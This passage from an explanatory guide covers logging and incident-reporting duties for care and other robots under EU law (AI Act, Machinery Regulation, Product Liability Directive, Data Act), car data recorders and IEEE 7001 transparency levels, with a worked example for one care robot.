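| | Someone was harmed | Nobody was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot followed the rule | The rule may be wrong or incomplete | The rule may be working, or nothing may have tested it |
| Robot broke the rule | The software may need correcting | This may be a near miss, or the rule may be too strict |

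The monitor reports only the cases in the bottom row. The developers need complaints, medical reports and accident investigations to find harm that occurred while the robot was following its rules. Suppose every robot in a retirement complex alerts the maintainer within 60 seconds, but the maintainer's phone is in an empty office at night. The monitor will report full compliance, even though a resident who falls at midnight may lie on the floor until morning.

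## Checking a robot's records against laws and standards

Developers who discover harm that their monitor missed may have to report it, and an authority may then ask for the robot's logs. As of October 2026, no EU law requires robots to carry a general-purpose recorder like the ethical black box. Several require logs for particular purposes, but most of these requirements have not taken effect yet, and an injured person can't always get the data.

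A law binds every company that sells in the countries it covers. A recognised standards body issues a formal standard after a set review process, and companies may ignore it unless a law or a contract requires it. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) gives the example of BS 7671, the British wiring standard, which is voluntary but is the most widely accepted way for electricians to show that they comply with the law. The draft recorder standard by Winfield and colleagues is a researchers' proposal that no standards body has adopted.

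### The European Parliament's call for black boxes

The idea of a legal duty goes back to the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution recommending that advanced robots have a "black box". The box would record data on every transaction the machine carried out, including "the logic that contributed to its decisions". This is stricter than the draft recorder standard, which makes the decision field optional. The Parliament also wanted an AI system's computations to always be reducible to a form people can understand, which is not yet possible for a robot controlled by a large learned model.

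The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a directive. But the Commission could refuse if it gave its reasons, as EUbusiness explained before the vote.

The Commission never proposed the directive that Parliament requested in its 2017 resolution, so the resolution doesn't show that robots must carry a recorder. The Commission later proposed the AI Act and a new Product Liability Directive, which cover logs and evidence but don't mention a black box for robots. It also proposed a directive on liability for AI, then withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act only partly carries out Parliament's other idea, a register of advanced robots. It sets up a public database for certain AI systems, whether or not they control a robot.

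### What the AI Act requires robots to log

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A *provider* develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a *deployer* is an organisation or person that uses it professionally. A care home that uses a robot is a deployer, but a family with a robot at home is not.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces that part of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to

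- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or an unplanned change that affects its compliance;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The article lists specific data only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. These must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A care robot's manufacturer therefore has to decide for itself which events are relevant.

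A manufacturer might log only error codes and software updates and claim that this is enough. An authority could object that a log without the robot's decisions can't be used to identify dangerous situations. The authority would have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question because the duty hasn't started yet. Builders who follow the advice to make the decision and motor-command fields compulsory should meet the duty under either interpretation.

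Article 19, as set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer the same duty. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. At the draft recorder standard's default settings, six months of sensor and motor records take up about 2 GB, but the images would take up about 970 GB in the draft's hexadecimal format. The Act doesn't specifically require images, so a builder can keep the sensor and motor records for six months and let the recorder overwrite the images much sooner.

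Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If a robot in a private home stores its log internally and sends nothing to the manufacturer, the manufacturer doesn't control the log, and the family isn't a deployer. The robot must be able to record events, but nobody has to keep the log. Uploading everything to the manufacturer would solve this but greatly reduce privacy. It would be better to require the robot itself to keep an encrypted log for a minimum period.

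### Which robots are high-risk, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on whether a system is high-risk under Annex III to the Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI, or Annex I, which lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery.

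| Robot | Basis | Does Article 12 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers people's emotions from their faces or voices | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranks patients for emergency treatment | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Is a medical device with AI that affects safety, and needs an outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | Yes, unless the Commission limits the duty | 2 August 2028 |
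| Is a machine with AI that affects safety, and needs an outside assessment | Annex I, Section B | Indirectly, through new machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Uses AI only for convenience | None | No | None |

A robot that combines several of these functions may have to meet more than one set of rules. The rescue robots in the constructed example might well be high-risk under the Act because they choose which casualty to help first. Arkin's armed robots would not be, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

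The fourth row matters most for robots, and the Omnibus changed it. The law firm Cooley explains that machinery makers had faced overlapping duties under two laws. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules. These must reflect Article 12 on logging, Article 19 on the provider's logs and Article 73 on incidents, but the Omnibus doesn't list Article 26, which contains the care home's duty to keep logs. That duty may therefore never apply to robots that are high-risk only as machinery.

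The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". AI that only assists the user or adds convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A manufacturer would struggle to present a fall detector as a mere convenience if the resident relies on it, since she may lie on the floor for hours when it fails. Even if the detector is a safety component, it is high-risk under Annex I only if the product law also requires an independent body to assess the robot. A WiFi connection alone doesn't meet this condition, because the Omnibus disregards assessments that concern only radio interference and similar risks unrelated to health and safety.

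A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. For example, a robot that reads emotions and goes on sale in November 2027 could still be sold legally years later without the required log. This exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design, which may happen quickly with a robot whose software changes every few months. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

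### Reporting a serious incident

The provider of a high-risk system must report any "serious incident" to the authorities in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident can count even if the system caused the harm indirectly, for example when a robot fails to call an ambulance.

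artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

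According to Blue Note Logic's summary of Article 26, a care home that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the duties in Article 73 apply to the care home, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A family has no such duty. If Rose's relatives assume that her robot had a bad connection and tell nobody, the manufacturer may never learn of the accident, and the 15-day period may never start.

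After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes, such as by updating the robot's software. It doesn't need their permission to make the change, so an investigator who wants the original software should copy it at once.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in 2027 and 2028. Robot manufacturers therefore probably have nothing to report under it yet. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 and published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version seems to have followed.

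Under the AI Act, providers of medical robots report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report injuries through the reporting system for medical devices, so an investigator who searched only the AI Act reports would miss an injury caused by a surgical robot.

None of this covers near misses. If a robot misses a resident's head by a centimetre, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it, although a record of the near miss might help prevent a later accident. A care home can collect such reports itself without waiting for a law.

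### The logging rules for machinery

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, contains the closest thing in EU law to an ethical black box for robots, although it covers only part of what a robot does. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until then.

Its Annex III requires two logs. The first records interventions in the machine and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and it must remain available for five years after each upload. After a care-robot accident, this log would help investigators find out whether a recent update had changed how the robot avoids people.

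The second log applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. They must be able to record data on the decision-making of their software-based safety systems, and these data must be kept for one year. Unlike Article 12 of the AI Act, this rule explicitly mentions decisions.

It is unclear whether the term "self-evolving" covers a model that stopped learning before the robot went on sale. Manufacturers of robots with such models will probably argue that it does not. But the danger to a person in the robot's path doesn't depend on when training ended, so a careful manufacturer should keep the log either way.

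The rule also covers only safety functions, which reduce the risks that the machine itself creates. A decision to brake in front of a person clearly belongs in the log, but a decision not to call for help after a woman slips off a chair probably doesn't, because the robot didn't create that risk. In Rose's case, the compulsory log might show why the robot avoided the furniture but not why it raised no alarm.

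Finally, the data serve only to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine meets the Regulation's requirements. The Regulation gives the injured person and independent investigators no access to the data. Some home robots may fall outside the rule, because the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is an obvious example and a care robot that lifts people is not, but some robots between them will be hard to classify.

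The further AI requirements that the Omnibus demands must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following *harmonised standards*. These are European standards, and products that meet them are legally presumed to comply. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace accidents, notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, but that its safety requirements still apply. Until it has them, manufacturers may rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

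### How an injured person can get the data

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It makes withholding a log risky for a manufacturer, though it doesn't require a recorder. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets.

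If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. A company that failed to produce crash data it held, as Tesla did in the Key Largo case, would face that presumption in Europe. The claimant would still have to show that the defect caused her injury, though the court can also presume this if the injury is typical of the defect.

The court also presumes a defect if

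- the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use;
- technical complexity makes the claimant's task excessively difficult even after disclosure, and she shows that a defect is likely.

The first of these presumptions gives the logging duties some force because, according to the directive's preamble, it covers products that lack the legally required means to log their operation. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, but it may not have that evidence if the robot's log is poor.

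The directive may encourage companies to record less, since a court can't order them to disclose data that never existed. This is a real risk for data that no law requires them to record, such as the robot's estimate that a woman on the floor was asleep. But a company with no log also has no records to show that its robot worked properly. Which effect is stronger will depend on how readily judges accept that a case is too complex for the claimant to prove.

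The deadlines for suing and for keeping logs don't match either. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, up to a limit of ten years after the robot went on sale. The AI Act lets companies delete logs after six months, so they may lawfully delete the evidence before she has found a lawyer. She or her family should write to the manufacturer and the care home as soon as possible, asking them to preserve the log.

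The resident may be able to see some of the data without suing. Under the EU's Data Act, the owner or renter of a connected product can request the data that its use generates, and products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to make this data accessible where feasible. The Act covers readings such as wheel positions, but not information that the manufacturer derives from them with complex algorithms. She may get some of that derived information under data protection law, which gives her the right to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. Personal data include what a system has inferred about her, so the copy should contain the estimate "asleep" if a company holds it.

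### Automated cars have recorders and investigators

Car rules are more specific because lawmakers had particular questions in mind. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without constant supervision by the driver. Such a car must have a *data storage system for automated driving*, which records when

- the system was switched on or off;
- it asked the driver to take over;
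- it began an emergency manoeuvre;
- it detected a collision;
- it had a severe failure.

These entries show whether the driver or the system was in control, so they can protect a driver who received control too late from becoming a moral crumple zone. But the storage system doesn't have to keep camera images or record why the car braked.

A separate *event data recorder*, governed by UN Regulation 160, stores speed, braking and other values from about five seconds before a crash. The EU has required one in all new cars since July 2024, but the data are anonymous, and EU rules reserve them for accident research and analysis by national authorities. Even with both devices, a car doesn't have the full decision record that the European Parliament wanted for robots in 2017.

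Cars have the advantage that, in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates their serious accidents. The board is independent of the agency that regulates cars, and it can issue recommendations but can't fine anyone. To keep the board's safety work separate from liability, US law prohibits the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still obtain the underlying data by other means.

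Social robots have no equivalent body. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive regulates workplace safety and investigates industrial accidents, and Winfield and Studley think its remit arguably extends to robots in hospitals and care homes. They found no agency responsible for investigating accidents with robots in private homes. Whether anyone is responsible for investigating an injury can therefore depend on where it happens, even when the robot is the same model.

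Winfield and Studley exaggerate, however, when they write that personal care robots in private homes "are not subject to any regulatory oversight". The manufacturer still has to meet product-safety law when it sells the robot. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has also required manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product killed someone or seriously damaged their health. This appears to cover a home robot that injures its owner. But the authority that receives the report normally decides whether the product is dangerous, which is a narrower question than why the accident happened.

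### IEEE 7001 and how to score a robot

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from an international association of engineers. According to UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*, Winfield led its development. The standard covers five stakeholder groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. For each group, it defines transparency levels from 0 (none) to 5. A buyer can use the levels to specify what a new robot must do, and an assessor can use them to score an existing one.

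Each group has its own scale because the groups need different information. The following table applies the scale for users, which is the easiest to illustrate, to an invented care robot. Its levels come from the draft that Winfield, Booth and colleagues described in 2021. The robot drives on wheels, has an arm controlled by a learned model, and estimates residents' moods from their voices.

| Level for users | What the robot must offer | Example robot |
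|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how it works, with typical situations | Yes, an illustrated guide |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Yes, a practice program on a tablet |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what it has just done | Yes, a "Why did you do that?" button |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if …?" | No |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user | No |

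The robot reaches level 3 for users. To reach level 4, it could answer questions such as "What would you do if I fell in the bathroom?" by running its planning software on the imagined situation and describing the result. A resident could then learn that the robot doesn't enter the bathroom before an accident happens there.

A high score on the scale for users doesn't guarantee a high score on the scale for accident investigators, which concerns the records available to them. For example, the button can give the resident a clear answer even if the robot never stores the reason. An assessor has to apply the investigators' scale from the published standard. Before paying for that assessment, a builder can check the recorder with five simpler questions, which are not the standard's levels.

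| Question | Example robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the log contain what the robot sensed and did, with times? | Ten records a second | Yes |
| Does it contain every decision? | Routes and calls for help, but not the arm's movements | Partly |
| Does it contain the options the robot rejected? | Only for routes | Partly |
| Could an outsider detect a change to the log? | The log has a hash chain, but nobody outside the company holds a digest | No |
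| Could an outsider read the log without the manufacturer? | The format is secret | No |

The two failures are the easiest to correct, because the manufacturer can send digests to an independent time-stamping service and publish the log format. The arm is harder to deal with because its learned model has no rejected options to log, so the recorder has to store what investigators need to rerun the model.

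Following IEEE 7001 doesn't make a robot legal in the EU, because IEEE 7001 is not a harmonised European standard. A care home can still require a particular IEEE 7001 level in its purchase contract, and the manufacturer then has to deliver it. This may be the quickest way to get a useful recorder, since the care home doesn't have to wait until 2028. BS 8611, the British guide to ethical design, can help the care home decide which harms the contract should cover.

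### The duties for one care robot

Suppose the manufacturer launches the same robot in October 2028 and a private care home in the EU buys one. The robot is not a medical device. Its learned model also helps it avoid people, so the robot counts as machinery with a self-evolving safety function. Its mood software is high-risk under Annex III. Suppose also that the Commission has issued the new machinery requirements on time. The table leaves out their details, which are not yet known.

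| Duty and status | Data needed | Retention period | Who may demand the data | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log safety decisions (law: Machinery Regulation) | Data on how the safety software reached its decisions | One year | National authority, with a reasoned request | Decisions unrelated to the machine's own risks, such as not calling for help |
| Log interventions and safety software (law: Machinery Regulation) | Interventions and software versions uploaded after sale | Five years after each upload | National authority, with a reasoned request | How the new software behaved |
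| Log the mood software's operation (law: AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least six months, unless another law differs | National authority | Any fixed list of data; logs that neither company controls |
| Report serious incidents (law: AI Act, Article 73) | Description of the incident, its likely cause and the correction | None in the article | National authority | Near misses and minor injuries |
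| Disclose evidence in a lawsuit (law: Product Liability Directive) | Relevant evidence the manufacturer holds | None | Injured person, through a court | Data that the robot never recorded or the company has lawfully deleted |
| Give access to product data (law: Data Act) | Readily available data from the robot's use | None | Care home, as owner | Information derived with complex algorithms |
| Give access to personal data (law: data protection) | The resident's data, including inferences about her | No longer than necessary | Resident | Data that don't concern her, such as motor faults |
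| Meet a level of IEEE 7001 (formal standard) | Records for the chosen level | As the contract specifies | Whoever the contract names | Everything, if the contract doesn't mention it |
| Follow the draft recorder standard (proposal) | Sensor, motor and, optionally, decision data | Until the recorder overwrites them | Nobody, unless a contract or law provides for it | Compulsory decisions, secure hardware and access rules |
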